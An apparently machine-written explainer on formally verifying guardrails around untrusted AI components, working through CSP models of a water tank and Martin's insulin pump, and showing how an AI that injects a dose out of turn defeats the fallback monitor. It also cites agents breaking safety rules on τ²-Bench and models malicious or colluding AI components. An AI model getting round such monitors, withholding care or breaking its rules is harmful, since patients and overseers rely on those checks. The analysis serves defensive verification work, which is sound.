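# Formal Verification of Guardrails Around AI Systems Whose Inner Workings Are Unknown

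## What a guardrail is and what a formal proof about one says

A guardrail is a mechanism that limits the effects an AI component can have. An AI component is the part of a larger system whose decisions come from a trained model, such as the software that picks the doses in an automatic insulin pump or the language model that decides which tool an airline's booking assistant uses next. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a design follows a stated rule. It is hard to apply to a large model directly, because nobody can yet work out from the model's learned numbers what it will do in every situation. But a guardrail can be small and simple enough to reason about, so engineers can assume that the AI component may do anything its connections permit and try to prove that the component and its guardrail together follow the rule.

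The idea is older than AI. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) compares it with nuclear reactor control rods, which drop under gravity when active control fails, and with relief valves, which open at a set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise. Neither device needs the rest of the plant to work properly.

Some guardrails sit inside the model. Developers train language models on human ratings of their answers, which makes approved behaviour more likely, and some add a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations and flags signs of deception, for example. Guardrails outside the model check what it does without changing the network. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent in τ²-Bench, a public benchmark, that must not cancel a trip once the passenger has flown any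 part of it. The benchmark puts this rule in the agent's instructions, but the agent can still cancel such a trip by mistake. A few lines of ordinary code in the cancellation function would block the request regardless of how the agent arrived at it.

Better models break such rules less often. When Hong and colleagues replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5, the share of τ²-Bench runs that violated a security or safety requirement fell from 52% to 20%. But a lower rate doesn't make violations impossible. Moving the check outside the model doesn't by itself make them impossible either, because many outside guardrails are themselves language models that judge the agent's actions. Hong and colleagues call these neural guardrails. Proofs mostly concern what they call symbolic guardrails, which decide by explicit rules.

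Testing and interpretability are two other sources of confidence in AI systems. Testing means running the real system on chosen inputs and recording what it does. Interpretability means studying a network's internal representations to try to explain how it arrives at its outputs.

### The parts and the events that join them

Most designs with an outside guardrail share a few parts. The environment is whatever the system acts on, such as a patient, an aircraft, or a database. A monitor observes events and determines whether the AI component may continue. Where stopping would be dangerous, a trusted fallback controller that is simpler than the AI can take over.

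```
                reading                reading
 ENVIRONMENT ------------>  MONITOR  ------------>  AI COMPONENT
      ^                        |                         |
      |                        | reading,                | action
      |                        | after takeover          |
      |                        v                         |
      |               FALLBACK CONTROLLER                |
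      |                        | action                  |
      +------------------------+-------------------------+
```

*Modelling a Guardrail for an AI Control System Using CSP* (Martin, 2024) describes an insulin pump with a monitor that reads the patient's glucose level but never inspects a dose. When the level climbs too high, the monitor sends the readings to a fixed dosing rule instead of the AI. Control engineers call this kind of design the Simplex architecture. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) instead places a gate on the AI's output. The gate examines each action a software agent proposes and allows, blocks or replaces it before it takes effect. The choice between the two designs depends on how quickly harm can occur. A bank transfer may be impossible to reverse, so the check has to come first, while glucose changes over several readings, which gives a monitor some time to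 react.

Every arrow in the diagram stands for events, such as reading a certain value or injecting a certain dose. The AI component's interface is the complete list of events through which it can affect or observe anything else. A proof about an unknown AI uses no information about the AI beyond this list.

### A model small enough to check by hand

A formal model describes each part of a system as a set of states, with events that lead from one state to another, and leaves out nearly everything else. For example, suppose an AI component controls the valves of a water tank. The tank has four states, levels 0 to 3, and level 3 is over the brim. The event *fill* raises the level by one, and *drain* lowers it by one or does nothing if the tank is empty. A *fill* at level 2 brings the tank to level 3, and the event *spill* follows.

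A trace is a finite sequence of events that the system can perform, such as ⟨fill, drain, fill⟩. The rule "the tank never spills" is a safety property, in a sense that Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made precise. Informally, a safety property stipulates that some bad thing never happens. The bad thing must happen at an identifiable point, and nothing that comes later can make up for it. Formally, let a property $P$ be a set of infinite executions. It is a safety property if, for every execution $\sigma$ outside $P$,

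$$\exists i\;\forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$ and $\beta$ is any continuation at all. After ⟨fill, fill, fill, spill⟩ no continuation helps. Compare "the tank is eventually full". No finite trace refutes that, because the tank may always fill later, and Alpern and Schneider class such a property as liveness. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A monitor has only the past and the action now before it to go on, which is why results about guardrails are mostly about safety.

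A model checker is a program that explores every reachable state of a finite model. Suppose the AI component may do *fill* or *drain* at any moment. The checker starts at level 0 and finds level 1 after one event, level 2 after two and level 3 after three, where *spill* is possible. It then returns a counterexample: ⟨fill, fill, fill, spill⟩. The model checker FDR searches breadth-first, so any counterexample it reports is as short as possible, according to Cocotec's *Refinement Checking*, a page of the FDR manual. FDR also stores the predecessor of each state it finds and rebuilds the trace by following these records back to the start.

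Now add a guard that counts fills and drains and does not permit *fill* when its count stands at 2. The checker explores pairs of tank level and guard count:

| Level, count | After *fill* | After *drain* |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| 2, 2 | not permitted | 1, 1 |

Three pairs are reachable, and none of them allows a spill. This table covers all of the guarded tank's infinitely many traces. It also covers every AI anyone might connect to the valves, since anything an AI does with them is a sequence of fills and drains.

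A person can reach the same result by induction. The level and the count are equal at the start, every permitted event keeps them equal, and the count never passes 2, so the level never passes 2. The equality is an invariant, meaning that it is true at the start and every step preserves it. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of safety properties rely on an invariant. The same argument works for a tank with any number of levels. Moon and Varshney prove their results deductively in this way, and a program named Dafny checks the proof.

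Exhaustive search doesn't require anyone to think of the invariant, but the number of states can become too large to check. A system of ten parts with ten states each can have ten billion combined states. In *The challenges and triumphs of CSP–based formal verification*, Roscoe and Antonino (2024) recount how Roscoe, after a career spent developing these methods, tried to model a blockchain and found that no check could include a remotely realistic number of blocks, agents and keys. A more abstract model that left out most of that detail was useful.

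### The same tank in CSP

Communicating Sequential Processes, or CSP, is a notation that Tony Hoare devised for parts that run side by side and interact through shared events. FDR takes its models in this notation. The guarded tank looks like this:

```
T0 = fill -> T1 [] drain -> T0
T1 = fill -> T2 [] drain -> T0
T2 = fill -> T3 [] drain -> T1
T3 = spill -> STOP

G0 = fill -> G1 [] drain -> G0
G1 = fill -> G2 [] drain -> G0
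G2 = drain -> G1

AI = fill -> AI |~| drain -> AI

SYSTEM = (AI [|{fill, drain}|] G0) [|{fill, drain}|] T0
```

The arrow denotes prefix, so `fill -> T1` performs *fill* and then behaves as `T1`. `STOP` does nothing. The box `[]` is external choice, in which a process offers both events and the processes running with it determine which one occurs. The symbol `|~|` is internal choice, in which the process itself determines which event it will perform. Parallel composition, written `[|{fill, drain}|]`, runs two processes together and lets the listed events happen only when both take part. The guard can therefore block *fill* in state `G2` by not offering it.

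The difference between internal and external choice matters for whether the system can get stuck. With internal choice, the AI may choose *fill* when the tank is at level 2. The guard then refuses *fill* and the AI refuses *drain*, so nothing more can happen. This deadlock can arise after ⟨fill, fill⟩. If the AI's definition had `[]` in place of `|~|`, the AI would always accept *drain* and the deadlock would disappear, although both versions have exactly the same traces. To tell them apart, FDR must also record which events a process may refuse. Using external choice would mean assuming that the AI cooperates with the guard, which is the wrong assumption for an unknown AI.

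The deadlocked tank still satisfies its rule, since it will never spill, and for a tank that may be good enough. But a system that delivers insulin to a patient or flies an aircraft needs a fallback controller that always has a next action available. Deadlock is easier to avoid with software agents. In Ray's account, a blocked action becomes a "no-op", a step with no external effect, and the agent can then propose something else.

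### The four premises

Write $G$ for the guardrail (the monitor and any fallback controller), $E$ for the environment model, and $\mathit{Safe}$ for the set of traces that respect the requirement. A proof about a guardrail then establishes that, for every component $A$ confined to the interface,

$$\mathrm{traces}(A \parallel G \parallel E) \subseteq \mathit{Safe}.$$

This is a statement about mathematical objects. It carries over to a real tank or a real patient only under four premises:

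1. The interface premise: the AI component acts only through the interface.
2. The environment premise: the environment behaves as modelled.
3. The monitor premise: the monitor, with any fallback controller, works as modelled.
4. The requirement premise: the stated requirement says what people care about.

If all four hold, nothing the AI does can break the requirement. None of them involves how the AI was trained, how capable it is or what it is trying to do. Moon and Varshney make the same point by listing what a user must still trust. The list includes the stated policy, the proof checker and the boundary between program and world, but not the AI model, its prompts or its training.

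The interface premise fails for the tank if the AI can also switch on a pump that the model omits. In software, Moon and Varshney's theorem assumes that every outside effect passes through the checked interface. They cite a Linux kernel flaw that lay dormant for nearly a decade to show that the layers beneath the interface can let a program escape.

How much a proof depends on its premise about the environment varies with the rule. One of Moon and Varshney's rules confines an agent to reading files inside a given folder, and applying it takes almost no model of the world because the rule concerns the action itself. The argument in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), which also concerns software agents, depends on where the monitor sits and what it is supposed to do, and uses no environment model. A rule about water or glucose levels does need a model, to connect valve commands or doses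 to those levels. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which sets out a programme for AI systems with quantitative guarantees, accordingly makes a "world model" one of three core components, along with a safety specification and a verifier, and asks that the model err on the side of allowing too many possible outcomes.

Following that advice makes the tank harder to guard. If *fill* can raise the level by one or two, as if the water pressure varied, the guard that stops at a count of 2 fails, with the counterexample ⟨fill, fill, spill⟩. A guard that stops at a count of 1 also fails. It allows ⟨fill, drain, fill, spill⟩, because the first *fill* may add two levels and the *drain* removes only one. The guard can no longer work out the water level by counting commands, so it needs a level sensor.

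The sensor adds to what the monitor premise must cover. The sensor must be right, the monitor must act in time, and the running program must match the model. Sometimes the monitor's own judgement is unreliable. Ray imagines an assistant that handles email and payments under several rules. Checking a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient takes only arithmetic, but enforcing a ban on sending personal information to unapproved addresses requires a classifier to recognise personal information, and the classifier can make mistakes. A proof that assumes the classifier is infallible moves this uncertainty into the monitor premise, where it is easy to overlook.

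The requirement premise can fail even when the proof is correct. An AI that drains the tank and keeps it empty forever satisfies "the tank never spills", but if the tank feeds a building's fire sprinklers, the building is in danger. A model checker can check a model against a formula, but people who know what the tank is for have to judge whether the formula captures what the building's owners wanted.

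## A proof worked through for an insulin pump run by an untrusted AI

People with type 1 diabetes stop producing insulin, the hormone that lets tissues absorb glucose from the blood, so they have to inject it. An overdose can kill within hours and a shortage within days, according to *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024), a paper about an insulin delivery system of that name. An artificial pancreas automates dosing with a sensor that measures glucose every few minutes, software that picks a dose, and a pump that delivers it.

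Martin, who works at the insurance market Lloyd's of London, asks whether such a device could be safe if an AI that nobody trusts picked the dose. Martin also considers two other settings in which an AI might meet something absent from its training data. One is a driverless car in thick fog on a narrow coastal road. The other is insurance pricing, where an AI could hardly have foreseen the asbestos claims that surfaced decades after insurers had priced the policies. The artificial pancreas has the advantage that a very small model can capture the danger.

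### PEPPER, the system behind the model

Martin's model is a much simplified version of PEPPER, a decision-support system that ran on a handheld device. A consortium from Oxford Brookes University, Imperial College London and a biomedical research institute in Girona developed PEPPER. It only recommended doses and the patient decided whether to take them, so it was not an artificial pancreas. Its recommender used case-based reasoning, an AI method that looks up similar past situations and adapts what worked then. A safety system ran alongside the recommender. It forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead, warned the patient of highs and lows, and could suspend an insulin pump when a low was coming.

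Martin quotes the conclusion of a 2020 feasibility study by Liu and colleagues, which called the safety system "a viable solution to reduce the number of adverse events". *Safety and feasibility of the PEPPER adaptive bolus advisor and safety system*, a later randomised trial by Avari, Leal and colleagues, compared the combined recommender and safety system with a standard dose calculator. The main analysis covered 54 people, who were each meant to use both for 12 weeks. Glucose was in the target range 62.5% of the time with PEPPER and 58.4% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.27). Time spent at low glucose didn't differ significantly either. The pump's manufacturer left the market during the trial and ten participants had to withdraw, which made a real benefit harder to detect. The trial did support PEPPER's safety, as the investigators attributed none of the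 adverse events to it.

PEPPER's safety system also limited recommended doses to those that a change of up to 30% in the patient's dosing ratios would give. The software replaced any dose outside that range with the nearest permitted one, which happened to about 5% of the doses proposed for a typical participant. Patients could also reject a recommendation, and twice a week clinicians reviewed what the recommender had learned.

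Martin's model has none of these checks on the dose. Its only protection is that the monitor can switch dosing to a fixed rule.

### The patient

Two whole numbers describe the patient, one for glucose and one for insulin. Both range from 0 to 9 in abstract units, with glucose starting at 5 and insulin at 1. Each time step begins with an event called *tock*. The patient then eats or doesn't, and exercises or doesn't. Next the sensor reports the glucose level, and finally the pump injects one unit of insulin or none.

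Here $g$ is glucose and $i$ is insulin at the start of a step, and $d$ is the dose at the end of the step. The following table gives the patient's whole physiology. The first row whose condition is true applies.

| Condition | Glucose reading and new level | New insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Meal, with $i > 0$ and $g > 0$ | $g$ | $i - 1 + d$ |
| Meal, with $i = 0$ and $g < 9$ | $g + 1$ | $d$ |
| Exercise, with $g > 0$ | $g - 1$ | $i + d$ |
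| No meal, with $i > 0$ and $g > 0$ | $g - 1$ | $i - 1 + d$ |
| Anything else | $g$ | $i + d$ |

If there is insulin in the body, a meal uses one unit of it and glucose stays the same. If there is none, the meal raises glucose by one. Exercise lowers glucose without using insulin, but it has no effect in a step with a meal, because the rows for meals come first. The model caps insulin at 9 because, without an upper limit, the patient could have infinitely many states and FDR could not finish its search.

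Two features of the table matter for the proof. Glucose never rises by more than one unit in a step, and the sensor reads glucose after the meal and before the injection. A dose therefore can't change the reading that prompted it, but it is in the body by the next meal.

### The monitor, the two dosers and the injector

The monitor receives each reading and decides which of two components will pick the dose. Its behaviour is easiest to see as two processes, one for before the takeover and one for after it. This version leaves out the information about meals and exercise, which the monitor passes on without using:

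```
WATCHING = tock -> measure?g ->
             if g == 9 then alert -> STOP
             else if g == 8 then signal_alg!g -> OVERRIDDEN
             else signal_ai!g -> WATCHING

OVERRIDDEN = tock -> measure?g ->
               if g == 9 then alert -> STOP
               else signal_alg!g -> OVERRIDDEN
```

In this notation, `measure?g` receives a value and calls it `g`, and `signal_ai!g` sends that value on. While readings stay at 7 or below, they go to the AI doser. A reading of 8 goes to the algorithmic doser instead, and so does every later reading, because no path leads from `OVERRIDDEN` back to `WATCHING`. A reading of 9, which the design is meant to prevent, triggers an alert that in a real device would tell the patient to take over.

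The AI doser must wait for a signal, and it answers each one exactly once, by injecting one unit or none. Martin writes this as an internal choice independent of the readings, so the AI may withhold insulin from someone whose glucose is climbing, or keep injecting when there is no need. Martin compares this to how researchers model an intruder when analysing cryptographic protocols.

The algorithmic doser, which is the fallback controller, gives a dose of one unit if the reading is above 3 and nothing otherwise. Martin expects this crude rule to make glucose swing up and down. The pump also has an AI doser because an AI that learns from experience might well do better. The last component, the injector, accepts a dose from either doser and delivers it to the patient without checking it.

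When the five components run in parallel, an ordinary step consists of seven events: *tock*, the choice about eating, the choice about exercise, the measurement, the signal to a doser, the doser's decision and the injection. The model doesn't constrain when the patient eats or exercises, so FDR has to consider every possible pattern of meals, exercise and AI doses.

### Turning the danger into a deadlock

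Martin wants to know whether glucose can ever reach 9, but the assertion that FDR checks doesn't mention glucose:

```
assert SYSTEM :[deadlock free [FD]]
```

The link is the `STOP` that follows the alert. Once the monitor has stopped, neither doser receives a signal, so the injector has nothing to deliver. The patient process can't start another step until an injection event takes place, so it waits forever and the whole system deadlocks. Since every alert leads to a deadlock, the alert never fires in a deadlock-free system.

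The FDR manual from the University of Oxford explains how the tool carries out such a check. It compares the system with a process that may do anything except get stuck:

$$DF(A) = \sqcap_{x \in A}\; x \rightarrow DF(A).$$

Here $A$ is the set of events the system can perform, and $\sqcap$ is internal choice over all of them. $DF(A)$ repeatedly picks an event and performs it. The system passes if it refines $DF(A)$, which is impossible if it can reach a state where it offers no event. `[FD]` stands for failures-divergences, the semantic model in which FDR tracks refusals and whether a process can run forever on internal steps without a visible event.

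If the deadlock check passes, the alert never fires, but a failure could come from an unrelated deadlock, such as a mistake in how the modeller connected the components. Whoever runs the check has to read the counterexample to find the cause. Checking whether any trace contains *alert* would be more direct, but it would miss other deadlocks, which the deadlock check catches. For instance, if the algorithmic doser had no response to low readings, the system could freeze without any alert, and a frozen pump delivers no insulin.

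### The unguarded pump fails

Martin ran the check on the system above and on a variant in which the monitor sends every reading up to 8 to the AI and never uses the algorithmic doser. The variant keeps the alert at 9, so FDR can detect the danger, but nothing acts to prevent it.

The guarded system passed and the unguarded one failed. Martin describes the counterexample as a patient who keeps eating while the AI withholds insulin. According to the patient's table, the first meal uses up the one unit of insulin in the body, so the reading stays at 5. With no insulin left, each later meal raises the reading by one. The next table compares this run with one that has the same meals and the same AI, but with the guard in place.

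| Step | Unguarded reading | Dose | Insulin afterwards | Guarded reading | Dose | Insulin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 9, alert | – | – | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The unguarded run has 33 events. It consists of four complete steps of seven events each, followed by *tock*, the two choices, the measurement and the alert. No shorter run reaches the alert, since glucose has to rise four times, can rise at most once per step, and can't rise in the first step because the patient starts with a unit of insulin.

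The AI in this run only picks "no dose" four times. A broken program or a badly trained network could do this as easily as a malicious one, and the model represents all three the same way.

### Why the guarded pump passes

One run that stays at 8 proves nothing about the others, so FDR checks them all by exhaustive search. The search is small because, at the start of a step, the guarded system can be in only 84 combinations of glucose level, insulin level and whether the takeover has happened. FDR also visits the states that occur during a step.

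A short induction gives the reason for the result. At the start of every step, the guarded system satisfies

$$g \le 8 \quad\text{and}\quad (g = 8 \;\Rightarrow\; i \ge 1).$$

In words, the condition is that glucose is at most 8, and if it is exactly 8 there is some insulin in the body. This is true at the start, when glucose is 5. Suppose it is true at the start of some step. The reading could reach 9 only if glucose were already 8 and the patient ate with no insulin left, which the condition rules out. So the reading is at most 8. If it is below 8, the condition is true at the start of the next step whatever dose follows. If it is 8, the monitor sends it to the algorithmic doser, which injects a unit because 8 is above 3, so the patient begins the next step with at least one unit of insulin, enough to absorb one meal.

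This argument doesn't depend on the AI's decisions, because they don't affect the condition below 8 and the AI has no control at 8. The proof therefore covers an AI that withholds every dose, one that picks doses at random, and one that behaves well for a year and then changes.

The argument also relies on the fallback controller only to inject at a reading of 8, so its threshold could be any number up to 7, instead of 3, and the check would still pass. The takeover doesn't have to be permanent either. If the monitor gave control back to the AI whenever the reading fell below 8, glucose could climb to 8 again, but the fallback controller would then inject another unit.

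Making the takeover permanent gives the patient better control afterward. Every reading above 3 then triggers a dose, so the next meal can't raise glucose above that reading. Once the reading has come down to 4, it never goes above 4 again. But after a single reading of 8, the patient permanently loses whatever advantage the AI had.

The timing is tight, because at a reading of 8 there may be no insulin in the body, and the next meal would take glucose to 9. The guard succeeds because the dose works by the next step and a meal raises glucose by only one unit. The proof would fail if insulin took two steps to work or a meal raised glucose by two units.

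### From the model patient to a real one

Martin calls the model's treatment of eating, exercise and insulin massively simplified. The model also leaves out illness, stress, sleep and the surrounding temperature, which all affect blood glucose. Martin writes that the monitor should check for dangerously low glucose too, but the paper omits this to keep the model simple. A version for real use would need a far more realistic model of the patient and considerable expertise in human physiology. Martin concludes that the exercise offers encouragement that this style of analysis could help people design guardrails, but that its success depends on how realistically they can model the environment.

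GlucOS shows some of what a real device adds. Like Martin's pump, it lets an untrusted machine-learning model choose doses and relies on a simpler, trusted controller for safety, but its guard works differently. The trusted controller calculates its own dose every five minutes, and the software tracks how far the untrusted model has departed from those doses over the past three hours. The model may exceed those doses by a total of at most three hours' worth of the background insulin the patient needs even without eating. Beyond that limit, the software cuts the model's doses back.

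Venugopalan and colleagues tested this guard on 21 simulated patients, using a model they had altered to give ten times the proper dose. The patients' average time in the target range fell from 88.44% to zero without the guard and to 78.22% with it. The simulation doesn't prove that the guard works for all possible models, but the simulated patients are much closer to real ones than two numbers between 0 and 9.

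One person has also used the full system to manage their own diabetes. During a week with the machine-learning model switched on, GlucOS used the trusted controller's command instead of the model's 27.1% of the time. A guard that intervenes this often has to be able to return control to the model, because under Martin's permanent takeover the model might have been locked out before the week ended.

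Venugopalan and colleagues also used formal proof on the code that delivers insulin. They rewrote it in the programming language that Dafny checks and found nine bugs. The bugs were in parts that had seemed less critical, such as the handling of user settings, which interacted with the dosing in subtle ways. None were in the core dosing algorithms. A model like Martin's has no user settings, so checking it could not have found bugs in how they are handled. Dafny can't produce code in Swift, GlucOS's language, so the researchers made the corrections in the Swift code by hand and wrote tests to check that the two versions matched.

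GlucOS also checks its model of the patient while it runs, by comparing the changes in the user's glucose with the changes it has calculated. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dl per hour faster than calculated, the software stops delivering insulin until the measured and calculated changes agree again. After two hours of disagreement, it tells the user to take over. Over 90 days, one user's glucose fell that much faster than calculated 9.0% of the time, and the longest episode lasted 65 minutes. When the researchers reviewed the most recent week with the user, exercise accounted for all five episodes that lasted at least half an hour.

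Those departures were towards low glucose, so they don't contradict Martin's result, which is only about high glucose. But they came from an ordinary activity, which Martin's model represents as a fixed drop of one unit, and they happened to a system whose designers had included far more physiology in their calculations. FDR has established that glucose never reaches 9 in any patient who behaves as the table's five rows describe, but this proof doesn't cover patients who behave differently.

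## Modelling an AI that may do anything

The proof for the insulin pump did not depend on the AI's doses, so it held even if the AI withheld insulin or dosed at random. CSP gives a general way to prove such results. The modeller replaces the AI with a process that can perform every trace the interface permits, and FDR checks the system once. If the check passes, the rule holds for any AI connected through that interface. But the modeller must state the interface correctly, and Martin's pump depends on an easily missed assumption about it.

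### Refinement, RUN and CHAOS

A process $Q$ refines a process $P$ in the traces model if every trace of $Q$ is also a trace of $P$:

$$P \sqsubseteq_T Q \iff \mathrm{traces}(Q) \subseteq \mathrm{traces}(P).$$

Here $P$ is the more permissive process and often serves as a specification. For the water tank, the rule against spilling becomes a process that can perform *fill* and *drain* in any order and never performs *spill*. The guarded tank refines this process. The unguarded tank doesn't, because ⟨fill, fill, fill, spill⟩ is one of its traces. In FDR's notation the check is `assert SPEC [T= SYSTEM`.

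Two standard processes can stand for a component when the modeller knows only its set of events $A$:

```
RUN(A)   = [] x:A @ x -> RUN(A)
CHAOS(A) = STOP |~| (|~| x:A @ x -> CHAOS(A))
```

The prefixes `[] x:A @` and `|~| x:A @` extend external and internal choice, respectively, to all events in the set $A$. RUN always offers every event in $A$, and the processes around it determine which one occurs. CHAOS selects the next event internally and may stop permanently at any point.

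RUN and CHAOS have the same traces, namely all finite sequences of events from $A$. They differ in that RUN never refuses an event from $A$, while CHAOS may refuse all of them. The guarded tank therefore never gets stuck with RUN in the AI's place, but with CHAOS it can get stuck before the first event.

### One check for every AI

Let $I$ be the AI component's interface, and let $C[X]$ be the whole system with the process $X$ in the AI's place. The argument has four steps.

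1. A component $A$ that keeps to the interface can perform only sequences of events from $I$, and $\mathrm{RUN}(I)$ can perform all of them. So $\mathrm{RUN}(I) \sqsubseteq_T A$.
2. CSP's operators preserve refinement, so $C[\mathrm{RUN}(I)] \sqsubseteq_T C[A]$.
3. FDR establishes that $\mathit{Spec} \sqsubseteq_T C[\mathrm{RUN}(I)]$.
4. Refinement is transitive, so $\mathit{Spec} \sqsubseteq_T C[A]$.

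The argument depends mainly on the second step, monotonicity, which means that a combination never gains a trace when one of its parts loses one. If two processes $P$ and $Q$ must agree on every event, the traces of their combination are the ones they share, $\mathrm{traces}(P) \cap \mathrm{traces}(Q)$, and removing traces from $P$ cannot add any to this intersection. The other operators are also monotonic.

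$\mathrm{RUN}(I)$ has a single state, so using it in place of a network with billions of parameters doesn't multiply the number of states FDR has to store. If the check fails, the claim about all AIs is false, because $\mathrm{RUN}(I)$ is itself a component with the interface $I$. The AI's events in the counterexample then describe a component that breaks the rule.

The proof covers an AI that learns, because learning changes which events the AI performs after which history, and RUN already allows every event after every history. The proof still applies if engineers retrain or replace the model, as long as the interface stays the same. It also covers a malicious AI, because the checker has already examined the worst sequence of events that such an AI could find. Two AI components that secretly cooperate are covered if each has its own RUN, since together the two RUN processes can perform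 every sequence of events over both interfaces.

The drawback is that the proof does not show whether the system is useful. `STOP` refines every specification in the traces model, because a process that does nothing breaks no rule. Trials are needed to find out whether the AI doses better than a fixed rule.

A trace check can't detect a stalled system either. To detect one, FDR has to check refusals, and CHAOS should stand in for the AI because RUN never refuses an event and a real AI might. The four steps work as before in the failures-divergences model, provided that the modeller treats an AI that computes forever without responding as one that refuses everything. If the system is free of deadlock with CHAOS, it is also free of deadlock with any other AI that keeps to the interface.

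### The intruder in security protocols

The method comes from computer security, where the unknown component is an attacker. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published what Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, calls a classic paper on the principles of cryptographic protocols. One of their protocols lets two people on a network confirm each other's identity. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for Alice but only Alice can decrypt it. Leaving out the steps for fetching keys, the protocol has three messages:

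1. Alice sends Bob a fresh random number and her name, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob returns Alice's number with a fresh number of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob can read the first message, so when Alice gets her number back, this seems to prove that Bob is there. The third message seems to prove that Alice is there.

*Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996) models the two parties as CSP processes and adds another process, "the most general intruder". The intruder can overhear or intercept any message, decrypt those encrypted with its own key, replay messages it can't read, and build new ones from the numbers it has learned. It is also an ordinary user of the network, so one of the two parties may choose to start a session with it.

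Lowe gave the intruder these abilities but no plan, and FDR found the attack. Alice starts a session with the intruder, who decrypts her number, encrypts it again for Bob and claims to be Alice. Bob replies with her number and one of his own, encrypted for Alice. The intruder can't read the reply but forwards it to Alice, who takes it for the intruder's answer and returns Bob's number, encrypted for the intruder. The intruder can now decrypt Bob's number and send it back to him, and Bob concludes that he has been talking to Alice.

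The protocol had been in print for 17 years before anyone broke it, and a mistaken proof of its correctness had been published. Lowe repaired it by putting Bob's name inside the second message, so that Alice, expecting a reply from the intruder, would notice that it came from Bob. FDR found no attack on the new version in a system with one initiator and one responder, each running once. To cover larger systems, Lowe proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on the small one. A model of a guardrail that is smaller than the real system needs a similar argument.

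Lowe's intruder is more restricted than RUN, because it can't send a secret number before learning it. RUN would include the trace in which the intruder sends Bob's number straight away by luck, so no protocol could pass. Paulson gives a similar reason for the usual assumption of perfect encryption, which is that no protocol could be secure without it.

Roscoe and Antonino ran into this limit when they modelled blockchains in which some participants are malevolent. Cryptography protects these systems, so they replaced CHAOS, which they write looks like the natural model of such a participant, with processes based on the protocol intruder. These processes can use only what they learn from the honest participants and what they can build from it.

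The same problem arises for any guardrail that relies on a secret. Suppose a software agent may make a payment only with a code that a human supervisor issues. An AI modelled as RUN can produce the right code unprompted, so verification fails however good the rest of the design is. To get a useful result, the modeller has to keep track of which codes the AI has seen and allow it to use only those. The proof then applies only to AIs that can't guess or compute a code, which is an assumption about their abilities.

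### An AI that doses out of turn

The insulin pump has no secrets, so nothing prevents a modeller from using RUN. Martin calls the AI doser "completely unpredictable", but the published definition is narrower than RUN:

```
AI_PANCREAS = signal_ai?g ->
                ((inject_ai!1 -> AI_PANCREAS) |~| (inject_ai!0 -> AI_PANCREAS))
```

The listing again leaves out the information about meals and exercise. The value of each dose is unpredictable but its timing is predictable, whereas Lowe's intruder can send a message at any time.

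The injector makes this difference important. In Martin's listing it accepts a dose from either doser at any time:

```
INJECTOR = (inject_ai?x -> inject!x -> INJECTOR) []
           (inject_alg?x -> inject!x -> INJECTOR)
```

After the takeover the monitor stops sending readings to the AI, but the AI is still connected to the injector. Martin's AI makes no use of the connection because it never doses without a reading. Now replace it with `RUN({|signal_ai, inject_ai|})`, where the brackets stand for all events on the two channels. The following run is possible if the patient eats in every step and doesn't exercise:

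| Step | Reading | Monitor sends reading to | Injector accepts | Insulin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | AI | 0 from AI | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | AI | 0 from AI | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | AI | 0 from AI | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | algorithmic doser | 0 from AI, unrequested | 0 |
| 5 | 9, alert | – | – | – |

The first three steps are the same as in the guarded run of Martin's original model. In step 4, the monitor passes the reading of 8 to the algorithmic doser, which is ready to give one unit. But the AI, without being asked, sends a dose of 0 to the injector first. The patient process accepts only one injection per step, so the step ends with no insulin in the body and glucose at 8. The patient eats again, and the reading rises to 9.

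The run has 33 events, as many as the shortest failure of the pump with no guard. The fallback controller took over on time and picked the right dose, but the dose arrived too late. Unlike in the earlier induction, a reading of 8 does not guarantee that the patient begins the next step with insulin.

Martin's own assertion would be an awkward way to discover this. The algorithmic doser is still holding its undelivered unit when the fifth reading arrives. If that reading is 8 or lower, the monitor tries to pass it on, and the AI can fill the injector twice more, once for the current injection and once for the next. The monitor is then waiting for the algorithmic doser, which is waiting for the injector, which is waiting for the patient process, which is waiting for the monitor. This deadlock takes 35 events and involves no alert. A deadlock that follows an alert takes at least 36, so FDR's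 breadth-first search would return the circular wait. A direct check on the alert avoids the confusion:

```
assert RUN(diff(Events, {alert})) [T= SYSTEM
```

The left-hand process can do anything except raise the alert.

Martin's result is still correct for the AI in the listing. Whether that AI is a fair model of the real one depends on how the engineers connect the real one to the pump. If the pump's software calls the AI as a function that returns a single value, the AI cannot dose out of turn. If the AI is a separate program that sends messages to the injector, it can, and a programming error that repeats a message would be enough to cause an extra dose.

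### An AI that never answers

Even a function call may never return, because the program can crash or loop forever. We can model this possibility by replacing the AI with `CHAOS({|signal_ai, inject_ai|})`. The system can now deadlock in its first step, after *tock*, the choices about eating and exercise, and the measurement. The monitor offers the reading, the AI refuses it, and no other component can continue. If the AI accepts the reading and then does nothing more, the deadlock occurs one event later.

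The direct check on the alert misses this failure, because an AI that is silent from the start stops the system before any reading of 9. The rule about high glucose then holds only because *tock* has stopped too. A real patient goes on eating after the pump freezes. The deadlock check catches the failure, so both checks are worth running.

### Two repairs

The obvious remedy for doses out of turn is a switch that disconnects the AI at takeover. Cocotec's *Defining Processes* describes an interrupt operator in FDR's notation that discards one process as soon as another performs an event. The modeller could write `AI /\ (cut -> STOP)` and have the monitor perform *cut* at a reading of 8.

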